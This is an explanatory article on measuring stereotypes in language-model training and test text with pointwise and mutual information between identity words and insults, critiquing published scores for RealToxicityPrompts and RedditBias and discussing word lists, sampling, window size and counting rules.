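# Mutual Information Between Identity Words and Insults as a Measure of Stereotypes in Training Text

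## What the measurement is and where it comes from

Mutual information between identity words and insults is a statistic that researchers use to check a collection of text for prejudice. The analyst lists identity words, which name groups of people ("immigrant", "woman", "Muslim"), and insult words, then counts how often each identity word occurs within a few words of each insult word. Some pairs would occur together by chance, so the analyst compares each count with the number expected from chance alone. For a single pair, this comparison gives the pointwise mutual information (PMI). The average PMI over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is the mutual information (MI) of the whole collection.

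*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence beginnings from web text. The Allen Institute for AI built the set to find out how often a language model completes a harmless-looking opening with something toxic. The identity words included "woman" and "immigrant", and the insults were single words such as "illegal". Zhang and colleagues reported an MI of 0.044 bit for the dataset, and a PMI of 4.01 for "immigrant" with "illegal" and 3.75 for "Muslim" with "terrorist". They called both PMI scores extreme and took them as a sign of "persistent prejudicial pairings", present even in prompts that look benign.

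That is a strong interpretation of three numbers. "Illegal" and "terrorist" are common words in news reports, and a count is the same whatever the writer meant by them. Whether the interpretation holds depends on what the numbers measure and how training text shapes a model.

### Corpora and language models

A corpus is a collection of text gathered for study or for training software. It can be a year of newspaper stories or several trillion words of web pages. For counting, a corpus is a long sequence of words, with no record of who wrote them or why unless the people who built it kept one.

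A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. (Most models also work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually follows, and repeats this across the whole corpus. In the next stage, called post-training, developers shape how the model answers people, for instance by rewarding helpful and polite replies.

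Suppose that in the pretraining text "immigrant" follows "illegal" far more often than "visitor" does. A model that gives "immigrant" a high probability after "illegal" will predict that text better than a model that treats the two words alike, so training pushes the model in that direction. Training does not distinguish grammatical patterns from prejudiced ones, since both help with prediction. This is the main reason people expect models to reproduce the statistics of their training text.

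Simpler systems provide evidence for the expectation that strong word pairings in training text carry over into a model. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, computed from the contexts in which each word appears. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that embeddings carry stereotypical connotations from their training text, which can lead to invalid inferences in systems that rely on them. Older, static embeddings are close to compressed tables of co-occurrences, so a strong pairing should show up in them. A current chatbot's output depends much less directly on co-occurrence counts, because the chatbot takes pages of context into account and post-training can change what it writes.

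### What the two scores measure

Even if writers placed "immigrant" and "illegal" independently, the two words would sometimes appear side by side, and more often the more common they were. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* describes PMI as a measure of how often two events occur together compared with how often they would if they were independent. A PMI of zero means that the pair occurs exactly as often as chance predicts. A positive score means it occurs more often, and a negative score less often. Because the score is a logarithm, 4.01 means that the pair occurs far more than four times as often as chance predicts.

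PMI is more useful than a plain count because it compares the count with what chance would produce. "Woman" is a common word, so in most corpora it will occur near many insults, as it does near many words of every kind. A ranking by raw counts would put it near the top just because it is common.

Winogender is a set of 720 test sentences about people in 60 occupations. Its designers used the pronouns "he", "she" and "they" four times each for every occupation, so Zhang and colleagues obtained a PMI of zero for every pronoun with every occupation. A PMI of zero means that the two are independent, so knowing the pronoun in a Winogender sentence doesn't help someone guess the occupation.

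MI quantifies that kind of guessing for a whole corpus. Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, explain it as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. In the RealToxicityPrompts audit, the variables are the two words in a co-occurrence, so MI measures how much better we can guess the insult word once we know the identity word near it, such as "Muslim". One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so 0.044 bit is very little.

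The audit reports two very high pair scores and an average, the MI, that is close to zero. Both can be true because the average weights each pair by how often it occurs, so an extreme score barely moves it when the pair makes up a small share of all the co-occurrences. The pair scores suggest that two pairings occur far more often than chance would give, while the MI suggests that, over the lists as a whole, identity words and insults pair off in nearly the proportions expected by chance.

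### From telephone engineering to stereotypes

The statistic comes from communication theory, the mathematics of sending messages over imperfect channels. In *Transmission of Information* (1961), Robert Fano used "mutual information" for the score of a single pair and treated the average as that score's expected value. Later writers used "mutual information" for the average and called the score of a single pair "pointwise mutual information" (PMI). Jurafsky and Martin call this a confusion of terminology, and it still confuses readers of older papers, in which "mutual information" often means PMI.

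*Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* brought the score into the study of language in 1990. Kenneth Church of Bell Laboratories and Patrick Hanks of the dictionary publisher Collins wanted a cheap way to measure which words go together. Psychologists already knew that people respond faster to "nurse" just after "doctor", but they collected such associations by asking people. A leading study had given 200 words to a few thousand subjects and recorded what they wrote in response. Church and Hanks instead computed the associations from news agency text, counting how often one word followed another within a window of five words. The five words that scored highest with "doctor" were "dentists", "nurses", "treating", "treat" and "hospitals".

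They wanted the statistic to help people write dictionaries and to help machines guess words. A scanner that cannot tell "farm" from "form" on a smudged page can choose "farm" if the neighbouring words are "federal" and "credit", because "farm" is much more likely there. They noted that IBM's speech group had used the same statistic to build language models for speech recognition. This was long before researchers used it to study the text that such models learn from.

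Church and Hanks noticed in passing that their counts reflected social attitudes. In 44 million words of Associated Press stories from 1988, "man" came before "woman" 256 times and after it 56 times. "Doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times. They described the table containing these figures as illustrating biases "ranging from sexism to syntax". They also warned that the score can mislead because it depends only on where words appear, not on what they mean.

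In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) looked for stereotypes in the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), a set of 570,000 sentence pairs for training software to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Paid workers created the pairs by reading a photograph's caption, without seeing the image, and writing a new caption that was definitely true, possibly true or definitely false of the photograph. Rudinger and colleagues suspected that workers inventing captions from so little would fall back on stereotypes, so they computed pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the words of the original captions and the words the workers wrote in response.

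Gender gave the clearest results. "Hairdresser" was the word most strongly associated with "woman", "gossip" was among the top five for "women", and "engineers" was among the top ten for "men" in the captions that might be true. Rudinger and colleagues also read individual sentences. For a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, one worker had written "The Muslims are terrorists" as something that might be true of the photograph. The prejudice in that sentence is clear without a statistic. Zhang and colleagues later singled out the same pairing of Muslims with terrorists in RealToxicityPrompts.

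In the same dataset, some of the highest-scoring partners for many words that name a race or nationality were the names of other races and nationalities. The association was real, but Rudinger and colleagues attribute it largely to the task's instructions, which asked workers for a definitely false caption. Workers could write one by replacing the race in the original caption with a different one.

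### Two meanings of "stereotype leakage"

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues call associations of this kind "stereotype leakage". The term refers to implicit associations in a corpus that link words for groups to particular traits or roles, such as "nurse" occurring with female pronouns. It is one of four biases they looked for in each dataset. The other three concern whether groups appear in proportion to the population, whether labels for equivalent text differ by group, and whether automatic scoring tools treat the groups differently. They measure stereotype leakage with PMI and MI. Insults are one choice of trait words, and for some other datasets they used occupations and personality traits.

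In their account, a high PMI identifies a stereotypical pair, and a high MI suggests entrenched stereotypes in the dataset. But both scores only measure how strongly words are associated. A list of fruits and a list of colours would also score highly, though the link between "banana" and "yellow" is not a stereotype. The social meaning comes from the word lists, and so from the judgement of whoever compiled them.

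The phrase also has an unrelated use. Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, apply it to stereotypes that pass from one language to another inside a multilingual model. They asked people in the United States, Russia, China and India to rate how their societies see various groups, on scales such as powerless to powerful, and compared the ratings with the associations of three models in the four languages. None of the 34 English-language respondents who passed the quality checks chose VDV soldiers, a Russian military unit, as a group they knew. Yet in English, GPT-3.5, the most capable of the three models, associated VDV soldiers with traits from the Russian stereotype, such as "confident" and "threatening".

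Zhang and colleagues treat stereotype leakage as a property of a text, while Cao and colleagues treat it as a property of a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues can therefore measure it without running a model, whereas Cao and colleagues did not count words in the training text.

### Three claims in one score

People who cite a figure like 4.01 often want to show that the words occur together more than chance would predict, that the text expresses prejudice, and that a model trained on the text has learned the pairing. Each claim needs different evidence.

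High PMI is direct evidence that words occur together, provided the counts are large enough to rule out chance, but it doesn't show why they do. "Illegal immigrant" is a stock phrase, so its two words score high regardless of who uses it or what attitude they express, much as "bread" and "butter" do.

Counting how often words appear together doesn't establish whether the text expresses prejudice, which depends on what the sentences mean. A report that a Muslim charity has condemned a terrorist attack adds one to the count for "Muslim" and "terrorist", and so does a sentence that calls a Muslim neighbour a terrorist. Counting can also miss prejudice that uses no insult word. In SNLI, for example, a caption about an African American man looking at butchered meat drew the response "A black man is in jail". Zhang and colleagues describe their two pairs as prejudicial, but the PMI figures support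 only the claim that the words co-occur. Establishing that the prompts express prejudice would require reading them.

Co-occurrence counts are even less direct evidence of what a model has learned. RealToxicityPrompts is a test set for trained models, so a pairing in it is at best a hint about their training text. Rudinger and colleagues did measure a training set. They said that their ultimate concern was the effect on models, but they examined only the dataset so that the results would not depend on any particular model. They concluded that bias in word co-occurrences is "likely to lead to overgeneralization" in many models. That prediction is reasonable, but testing it requires querying a model. Even if a model repeats the pairing, it may have learned it from another part of its training text, and the surest way to find out is to retrain it on different text. Cao and colleagues could measure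 what GPT-3.5 associated with each group, but they could not retrain it without one of the languages to see where the associations came from.

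## Choosing the text and the word lists

The analyst first chooses a text, a list of identity words and a list of insults. The choice of text or lists can determine the result. A collection may show a strong association because its makers searched for examples of it, or no association because they balanced every pair of identity word and insult. The counts also include every match for a listed word, even where the word has a different meaning from the one intended.

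### Text sampled by toxicity

RealToxicityPrompts, the source of the 4.01 for "immigrant" with "illegal", was sampled by toxicity score, so it does not represent ordinary web text. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) started from OpenWebText, about 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. They split the documents into sentences and scored each one with Perspective API, a commercial tool that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to make people leave a discussion. They then drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the 0–1 scale.

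Half of the sentences therefore scored 0.5 or more, the level that Gehman and colleagues count as toxic. Only 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText score that high, though the comparison is rough because documents are longer than sentences. Gehman and colleagues oversampled toxic text because it is rare online and a test of toxic completions needs a lot of it.

Next they cut each sentence in two, using the first half as the prompt and the second as the continuation. After cleaning, the set had 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. The toxic share fell from half to 22% because toxicity is usually in only one half of a sentence. Many harmless-looking prompts are therefore the openings of hostile sentences. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a language model, notes that the human-written continuations of low-toxicity prompts are relatively toxic because of the sampling. Zhang and colleagues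 find prejudicial pairings "even in 'benign' prompts", but prompts sampled this way are not typical of benign web text. Cutting the sentences also removes pairs, since an identity word in the first half is separated from any insult in the second.

Sampling for toxicity can either inflate or shrink the association between identity words and insults. Suppose that in a million sentences, 10% contain an identity word, 1% contain an insult, and 0.1% contain both, so the two are independent. Two analysts sample these sentences using different toxicity scorers. Both keep 1% of the sentences with neither kind of word, 2% of those with only an identity word, and 50% of those with both. Scorer A rates any insult as toxic, so the first analyst also keeps 50% of the sentences with only an insult. Scorer B gives high scores only to insults that occur with an identity word, so the second analyst keeps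 5% of the sentences with only an insult.

| Sentence contains | All text | Sample from scorer A | Sample from scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Insult only | 9,000 | 4,500 | 450 |
| Identity word only | 99,000 | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Neither | 891,000 | 8,910 | 8,910 |
| Both, relative to chance | 1.00 | 0.64 | 2.51 |

Identity words and insults occur together less often than chance predicts in scorer A's sample and two and a half times as often as chance predicts in scorer B's, even though the original text is the same. Words that are independent in that text stay independent in a sample only if the sampling rate for passages with both kinds of word, multiplied by the rate for passages with neither, equals the rate for passages with only identity words multiplied by the rate for passages with only insults.

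Perspective API partly resembles scorer A. Gehman and colleagues warn that tools of this kind overrate text that merely mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and that they rely heavily on swearwords and slurs. The effect on a single pair, however, depends on whether the two words together raise the toxicity score more than the same words do in other pairs. A sentence about illegal immigrants may well score higher than one about illegal parking, which would push the 4.01 up. The direction of the error is unknown without the sampling rates for those sentences.

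Gehman and colleagues released toxicity scores for the whole of OpenWebText, so an analyst can avoid this problem by counting pairs there instead, or by weighting each sampled sentence by how common its score range is. OpenWebText has its own slant, because it includes only pages whose links reached a minimum popularity on Reddit. Many of those pages are news articles, although Zhang and colleagues describe the prompts as Reddit-based, which suggests forum posts.

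### Text found by searching for the stereotype

Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) built *RedditBias* by searching Reddit comments for prejudice, because they wanted real conversations for testing dialogue models. For each of five kinds of bias, they listed names for a minority or disadvantaged group and negative attributes that sociologists had recorded as stereotypes of it. They paired every name with every attribute and searched 3.33 years of comments for each pair. To catch more prejudiced statements, they added the verb, searching for "jews are" rather than just "jews". They kept only comments shorter than 150 characters.

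RedditBias includes a comment about what time Muslims pray only if the comment also contains one of the attributes, so it can't be used to estimate how often people on Reddit mention Muslims without a stereotype. Each group also had its own list of attributes. "Terrorist" was on the list for Muslims and "greedy" was on the list for Jews, and no search paired "terrorist" with Jews or "greedy" with Muslims. The collection would therefore link each attribute to one group even if Reddit users applied both attributes to every group equally often.

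Zhang and colleagues measured an MI of 1.02 bits in RedditBias and took it as confirmation that the dataset is saturated with strong associations. They were right, but the figure partly reflects the searches used to build the dataset. Reddit users determined how many comments each search returned. An analyst could fairly compare "terrorist" with "dangerous" as attributes of Muslims, because Barikeri and colleagues searched for both.

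### Text built from templates

Template datasets have the opposite problem. Their makers write a few sentence frames and fill the slots from lists, so the makers decide the association between the words. Winogender, with its balanced pronouns, is one example. Another is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 sentences for testing whether emotion-detection software treats people differently by race or gender. It combines each person word, such as "Alonzo", "Amanda" or "my daughter", with each emotion word, such as "angry" or "ecstatic", so Zhang and colleagues put both PMI and MI at about zero.

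HONEST, a test for hurtful completions in several languages, gets a zero for a different reason. It combines 28 identity terms with 15 frames to make 420 prompts per language, such as "The woman is known for" followed by a blank. A model fills the blank, and a program looks the answer up in a list of hurtful words. The prompts themselves contain almost no words that an identity word could pair with. Zhang and colleagues report PMI and MI of essentially zero here too, but this doesn't show that the words are independent, because the formula divides zero by zero when there are no co-occurrences.

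Zhang and colleagues handled HolisticBias more carefully. *I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) introduced this dataset, which consists of sentences like "Hi! I'm a Buddhist." Zhang and colleagues searched it with a five-word window, found no valid pairs, and concluded that PMI and MI do not suit it. The same conclusion applies to HONEST. Because the datasets' makers wrote the sentences themselves, none of these zeros shows that they found a less prejudiced source of language.

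### How people make the lists

HolisticBias is more useful here as a source of identity words. Smith and colleagues gathered nearly 600 descriptors across 13 categories, including race, religion and disability, and consulted both experts and people with lived experience of the terms. The dataset combines these descriptors with 30 nouns and 26 sentence templates, with singular and plural forms, to make over 472,000 sentences (*Multilingual Holistic Bias*, 2023). Consultation helps because outsiders tend not to know which words a group uses for itself, and without those words the counts will mainly cover text in which others talk about the group.

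HurtLex is a common source of insults. Bassignana, Basile and Patti (*Hurtlex*) started with a list of Italian hate words that the linguist Tullio De Mauro had sorted into 17 categories. They expanded it using computerised dictionaries that link words by meaning, then translated it with software and expert checking. The University of Turin, where they worked, describes versions in more than 50 languages. *Cross-lingual Capsule Network for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2021) used 6,287 words and phrases from the English version and 4,286 from the Italian.

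Automatic expansion on that scale introduces errors. For *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), a native speaker checked the 3,015 Czech entries and accepted 2,231 (74%) as correct Czech words. The check was lenient, since slang and regional words passed, and it did not cover whether the words were hurtful. The rejected 26% probably distort a count very little, because strings that are not Czech words seldom appear in Czech text. Real words that are not insults distort it more, because they match constantly.

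One of these is "homosexual", which HurtLex lists as a hurtful word. Nozza, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) disagree with that label in *Measuring Harmful Sentence Completion in Language Models for LGBTQIA+ Individuals*, though they kept the lexicon for their tests. The entry causes a bigger problem in a co-occurrence count, because "homosexual" is also an identity word, and a word on both lists can pair with itself. Something similar happened when Zhang and colleagues audited StereoSet, a collection of stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences that crowdworkers wrote. Professions served as both groups and traits, and "teacher" with "teacher" was among the ten strongest pairs, with a PMI of 3.08. Removing the overlap between the lists prevents this and takes a minute.

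### Plurals, spellings, names and "black"

Researchers also have to decide which forms of each listed word to count. Nozza and colleagues used only singular identity terms, which is sensible for a template such as "The homosexual should work as". Doing the same with ordinary text would be a serious mistake, since many sweeping statements about groups use the plural, as in "immigrants are" or "Muslims are". A common shortcut is the wildcard, an asterisk that stands for any ending. Barikeri and colleagues used "greed\*" to find both "greed" and "greedy". Wildcards work badly for short words. For example, "black\*" would add "blackmail" and "blackberries" to a count of racial terms.

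Misspelling is a bigger problem for insults than for identity words, because people disguise insults to get past filters. To build a Chinese lexicon of sexist terms, *SWSR* (2021) merged four existing lists, then used software to add likely typing errors and the five most similar words for each entry. The result had 3,016 terms. Similarity here is based on the contexts in which words appear, so this step can add harmless words along with variants of an insult, and somebody has to read the additions.

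A program that counts single words cannot match phrases. This may well be why Zhang and colleagues found no race words among the fifteen strongest pairs in their audit of RedditBias. They blamed a gap in the original search patterns, but Barikeri and colleagues had retrieved 3,000 comments with their race searches. Several of the search terms were phrases, such as "black people" and "drug dealer".

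Names are a risky substitute for identity words. "Amanda" suggests a woman in most English text, but a surname is weak evidence of anyone's race. A name in a sentence also belongs to the person mentioned, not the writer. Zhang and colleagues blur this distinction when they infer from names that RealToxicityPrompts contains too many "male-authored prompts". Surnames can also look like insults. One of their examples of extreme toxicity is a news sentence about a man's nephew, which Perspective API scored at 0.64. They attribute the score to "identity-laden slurs", but the word in question appears to be the man's surname.

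The word "black" can refer to people, a colour or a surname, and it is also part of "black market". An analyst can require a following noun, as in "black people" or "black woman", but this misses "blacks", a form that hostile writers often use. Capital letters help in text whose editors write "Black" for people. Barikeri and colleagues converted every comment to lower case, a routine step that removes this clue. They also put "arabs" and "islam" on the list for Muslims. Many Arabs are not Muslims, and Islam is a religion, so a count from that list mixes hostility to an ethnic group, hostility to believers and criticism of a faith.

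Barikeri and colleagues describe a trade-off between longer lists and cleaner ones, and generally chose short lists of precise terms. That seems right for PMI, because the analyst can describe the gap left by a missing word, whereas an ambiguous common word can dominate the counts for the words around it.

### Are "illegal" and "terrorist" insults?

Zhang and colleagues describe their list for RealToxicityPrompts as single-word insults, but the two pair scores they highlight depend on "illegal" and "terrorist", which often are not insults. "Illegal" describes acts, goods and legal status, and becomes demeaning when a writer uses it as a noun for a person or to suggest that someone's existence is a crime. "Terrorist" is an accusation, and a fair description of some people, but it becomes an insult when a writer applies it to someone because of their religion.

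This doesn't mean an analyst should ignore the words. "Terrorist" is on the RedditBias list too, where it makes more sense, because Barikeri and colleagues called it a stereotypical attribute and had people read the comments retrieved with it. *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection* (2023) offers a better solution, a lexicon called HATELEXICON. Thirteen annotators in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya supplied terms for their own countries, and the others from the same country checked them. The lexicon has separate classes for slurs, names of targeted groups, and neutral words that often appear in hateful contexts, such as "Frauenquote", German for a quota for women.

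"Illegal" and "terrorist" belong in that neutral class. The analyst can then compute the scores twice, once with insults alone and once with the neutral words added, and report both. For RealToxicityPrompts, the first version would exclude the scores of 4.01 and 3.75. If the remaining pairs still scored high, the evidence of prejudice in the text would be much stronger than it is now.

### What no pair of lists can catch

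Even the best word lists miss some prejudice, because many slurs name a group and insult it in a single word. A co-occurrence needs two words, so a slur on its own adds nothing to the score. This can make a hostile text look less prejudiced than a mild one, since writers who use a slur for immigrants don't need to write "immigrant" next to an insult. The remedy is to count slurs separately and report their frequency beside the PMI.

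Many stereotypes contain no negative word. Lommel, Eder and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negative Stereotypes*, read a random sample of 200 stereotypes from StereoSet and found that almost 40% were not negative. Their own examples include "Women make good cooks" and "Jews work in finance". The offence often lies in the small words around the trait, so adding words like "cooks" and "finance" to a list of traits is only a partial solution. Lommel and colleagues wrote plain sentences about five groups, some with stereotypes and some with ordinary facts, then varied the wording and asked members of each group which versions were abusive. On average, they judged 47% of the plain sentences abusive, compared with 66% when "all" came before the group and 6% when "some" did. A co-occurrence count misses this difference, because "All Jews are successful" and "Some Jews are successful" add the same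 amount to it.

A sentence can also demean someone by what it implies. Nozza and colleagues cite a model's completion, "The demisexual was hired as a joke". (A demisexual person feels sexual attraction only after forming an emotional bond.) No word in it is hateful, and adding "joke" to an insult list would bring in thousands of harmless sentences.

Pronouns can hide which group an insult targets. If one sentence mentions immigrants and the next says "They are parasites", the nearest word for the group is "they". Putting "they" on the identity list would add many references to politicians, football teams and objects to the counts. Software can try to link each pronoun to the noun it stands for, but its mistakes then become part of the measurement. Some of those mistakes may follow stereotypes, which datasets like Winogender are designed to detect.

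Even when a word list does find a group, the match is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues found gendered words in 76% of the sentence pairs in SNLI. They chose not to use these matches to compare toxicity and sentiment scores between groups, because keywords miss implicit references and cannot distinguish the subject of a sentence from its object. However, the PMI and MI scores they report for the same dataset also rely on keyword matching.

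### Testing a list

Published evidence suggests that word lists need testing before use. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021), an overview of detection methods, cites a finding that people judged only a small percentage of a lexicon's matches to be hate speech. RedditBias did better because its searches were narrow. People read 11,873 of the retrieved comments and judged 8,078 (68%) to express the stereotype. The share ranged from 52% for the searches about Jews to 87% for those about race. About a third of the comments they read did not express the stereotype, even though the searches were designed to find prejudice, so a plain window count over general text will probably have a higher share of false matches.

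Barikeri and colleagues also show how to do the labelling. Three annotators trained on a small trial set, which brought up hard cases such as sarcasm and comments that quote someone else's prejudice. The researchers refined the instructions before the main work began. Another annotator then relabelled 100 of the comments. Agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so even careful readers differ over a fair number of comments.

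The sample has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. Nozza and colleagues checked 13 sentences that Perspective API had flagged as attacks on demisexual people and found that 4 were positive or neutral. The share of true hits was therefore 69%, but with so few sentences the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 87%. With 200 sentences and a similar result, the margin would be about six percentage points either way.

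A workable test has four steps:

1. Fix both lists before looking at any PMI score. Then draw matches at random, with a minimum number for every entry, so that a few common words don't fill the sample.
2. Show each match in its full sentence to at least two people who know the language well, including members of the groups concerned where possible. Ask whether the identity word refers to people of that group, and whether the insult word demeans anyone. (Whether the insult is aimed at the group is a separate question, about the pair and not the lists.)
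3. Have the same people read some random sentences that the lists did not match, and note any that demean a group. Matches alone can't reveal what a list misses.
4. Report the share of matches that passed both questions, entry by entry and for the lists as a whole, with the number of sentences labelled and the level of agreement. In the overall figure, weight each entry by how often it matches in the corpus.

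## Counting pairs and computing PMI

Once the lists are ready, a program can split the text into words, find the listed ones, and record each insult word that occurs near an identity word. Calculating PMI then takes one line of arithmetic, but the score depends heavily on how the analyst set up the count.

### Splitting the text and matching words

Tokenising splits text into pieces called tokens. A simple rule is to treat every unbroken run of letters as a word. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) prepared English Wikipedia this way, converting the text to lower case and keeping only runs of the letters a to z. The rule works for most English prose but causes errors in an audit of prejudice. "Anti-immigrant" becomes "anti" and "immigrant", so a description of a policy counts as a mention of immigrants. "Low-life" becomes "low" and "life",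 so the count misses the insult. "Québécois" breaks into three fragments that match nothing. An easy way to find entries in the word lists that will never match is to run the lists through the same program and look for any that come out in pieces.

The program then looks up each token in the two lists. To count a phrase such as "black people", it must first join the two words into a single token. It should also add up the counts for "immigrant" and "immigrants" before computing any score, because averaging the two forms' scores would give a rare form as much influence as a common one.

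Words on neither list should stay in the text. In the Wikipedia study, the researchers deleted everything except nouns before measuring distances, so their 16-word window held 16 nouns and covered several lines of the original text. That may suit a study of concepts, but in an audit it would pair identity words with insults from other sentences.

### Choosing the window

The window sets how far apart two words can be and still count as a pair. Church and Hanks chose five words as a compromise after looking at how far apart related words usually are. In their 1988 news text, whenever "bread" and "butter" occurred within five words of each other, they were exactly two words apart, but the distance between "man" and "woman" varied widely. Church and Hanks concluded that small windows capture fixed expressions, while larger ones capture words related in meaning.

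Hostile statements about groups can put the identity word and the insult side by side or far apart. In the fixed expression "illegal immigrant", the two words are adjacent. In "The immigrants who moved in next door last spring are stupid", "stupid" comes nine words after "immigrants". A window of three to five words will catch stock phrases, adjectives directly before a noun, and short statements such as "immigrants are stupid", but it will miss the longer sentence. A narrower window also produces fewer co-occurring pairs, as *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) notes.

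Using the whole sentence as the window recovers the remark about the neighbours, but it also adds pairs from sentences like "The women's group called the senator a liar", in which the insult is aimed at someone else. Long sentences contribute many such pairs.

When pairs are counted across whole documents, the count mostly reflects topic. An article about an immigration bill may contain "immigrant", "illegal" and a quotation in which one senator calls another stupid. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) says that word embeddings built from very large windows, such as sentences, paragraphs or documents, should group words by topic. *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models* (2017) also describes embeddings from larger windows as more "topical", and those from smaller windows as better at grouping words with similar functions. Neither work is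 about insults, but embeddings come from the same kind of co-occurrence, so the pattern should also hold for counts of identity words and insults.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, counted pairs in the pretraining text of two language models using a window of 40 words on either side, usually a few sentences. A window this wide helps when the words are rare, because a narrow one might yield no pairs, but in many of the pairs it adds, the two words will share only a topic.

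An analyst can also define closeness by grammar. A parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence, can link "stupid" to "immigrants" across the eight words between them and leave out "liar" in the senator example. The *Primer* describes grammar-based windows for word embeddings. But parsers make mistakes, especially on the misspelled and unpunctuated text where insults are common.

The window size can change a pair's score even when the text stays the same. In an invented corpus, "illegal" would be expected by chance 10 times in any given position near "immigrant". It actually occurs 1,000 times in the position just before "immigrant" and 10 times in every other position. With a window of one word on either side, the pair occurs 1,010 times, about 50 times as often as expected by chance. That ratio falls to about 11 with five words on either side and 2.2 with 40, because each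 wider window adds positions where "illegal" is no more common than expected.

Zhang and colleagues used a window of three words on either side for StereoSet and five words for HolisticBias, and they give no window with the RealToxicityPrompts scores. This makes their scores hard to compare across datasets, as do the different word lists. It is sensible to count twice, once with five words on either side and once with whole sentences, and to report both results. If the score is much lower for whole sentences, a stock phrase probably accounts for most of the five-word score. Keeping separate counts for insults before and after the identity word also helps, since "illegal immigrant" and "immigrants are illegal" are different kinds of statement.

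A window of any size should stop at the end of a document. Otherwise it will pair the last words of one web page with the first words of the next.

### Counting repeated matches

Listed words often occur more than once in the same passage. Take an invented sentence: "The minister said immigrants were not criminals, and that calling immigrants stupid was stupid." It contains two mentions of immigrants, one of criminals and two of "stupid". The number of co-occurrences depends on the rule:

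| Counting rule | "Immigrants" with "criminals" | "Immigrants" with "stupid" |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair within 3 words | 1 | 2 |
| Every pair within 5 words | 2 | 2 |
| Every pair in the sentence | 2 | 4 |
| Within 5 words, at most once per mention of immigrants | 2 | 1 |
| At most once per sentence | 1 | 1 |

(The minister is defending immigrants, and every rule still counts the sentence as evidence against them.)

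Church and Hanks had the same problem with a news story about library workers who were "prohibited from saving books from this heap of ruins". Their program counted "prohibited" once but "prohibited" followed by "from" twice, so the pair had a higher count than "prohibited" itself. Yahia and colleagues avoided this by counting each occurrence of a word once, no matter how many matches were near it.

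For an audit, it seems better to count at most one co-occurrence per mention of the group. The result is the number of mentions with a given insult nearby, which is easy to explain. This rule also limits the influence of a single comment that repeats an insult twenty times. However, such a comment then counts no more than a mild one, which is a drawback if the analyst wants to measure how intense the hostility is.

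Some methods also give closer pairs more weight. According to *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models*, with a window of three words, a word two places away has a weight of two-thirds in word2vec and one-half in GloVe, two common programs for building embeddings. In the Wikipedia study, neighbouring nouns counted 16 times as much as nouns 16 places apart.

Researchers can also weight pairs by distance without noticing when they use a sliding window. *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026), which estimates how uncertain a PMI score is, moves a five-word window one word at a time through the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English. The corpus has 981,716 words and yields 979,716 windows. Two adjacent words appear together in four windows, but words four places apart share only one, so adjacent pairs count four times as much.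 This favours stock phrases such as "illegal immigrant". Unweighted counts are easier to check by hand because each one corresponds to a passage that someone can read.

### The formula

For an identity word x and an insult word y, the formula is:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x, y) is the probability of the pair, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of the two words. If the words were independent, the probability of the pair would be P(x) × P(y), so the fraction is the pair's actual frequency divided by the frequency expected by chance. The base-2 logarithm turns a fraction of 1 into a score of 0, 2 into 1, and 4 into 2.

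The table below shows invented counts for 1,000 co-occurrences of three identity words with three words from an insult list, with the PMI of each pair in brackets.

| | illegal | terrorist | stupid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigrant | 80 (3.00) | 5 (−1.00) | 15 (−2.42) | 100 |
| Muslim | 5 (−1.00) | 60 (2.58) | 35 (−1.19) | 100 |
| woman | 15 (−2.42) | 35 (−1.19) | 750 (0.23) | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

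"Immigrant" and "illegal" account for 80 of the 1,000 co-occurrences, so the pair's probability is 0.08. Each word appears in 100 of them, so each has a probability of 0.1. If the words were independent, the pair's probability would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 10 co-occurrences. The pair occurs 8 times as often as that, and since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, its PMI is 3.00. "Muslim" and "terrorist" occur together 6 times as often as expected by chance, so their PMI is 2.58.

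"Woman" with "stupid" is by far the most common pair, with three-quarters of all co-occurrences, but its PMI is only 0.23, a distant third. Both words are so common in this table that 640 co-occurrences would be expected by chance, and the actual count of 750 is only 1.17 times as many. The excess of 110 co-occurrences is still larger than the excess of 70 for "immigrant" with "illegal". A reader who wants to know which pairing does the most harm may care more about the 750 co-occurrences than about the ratio.

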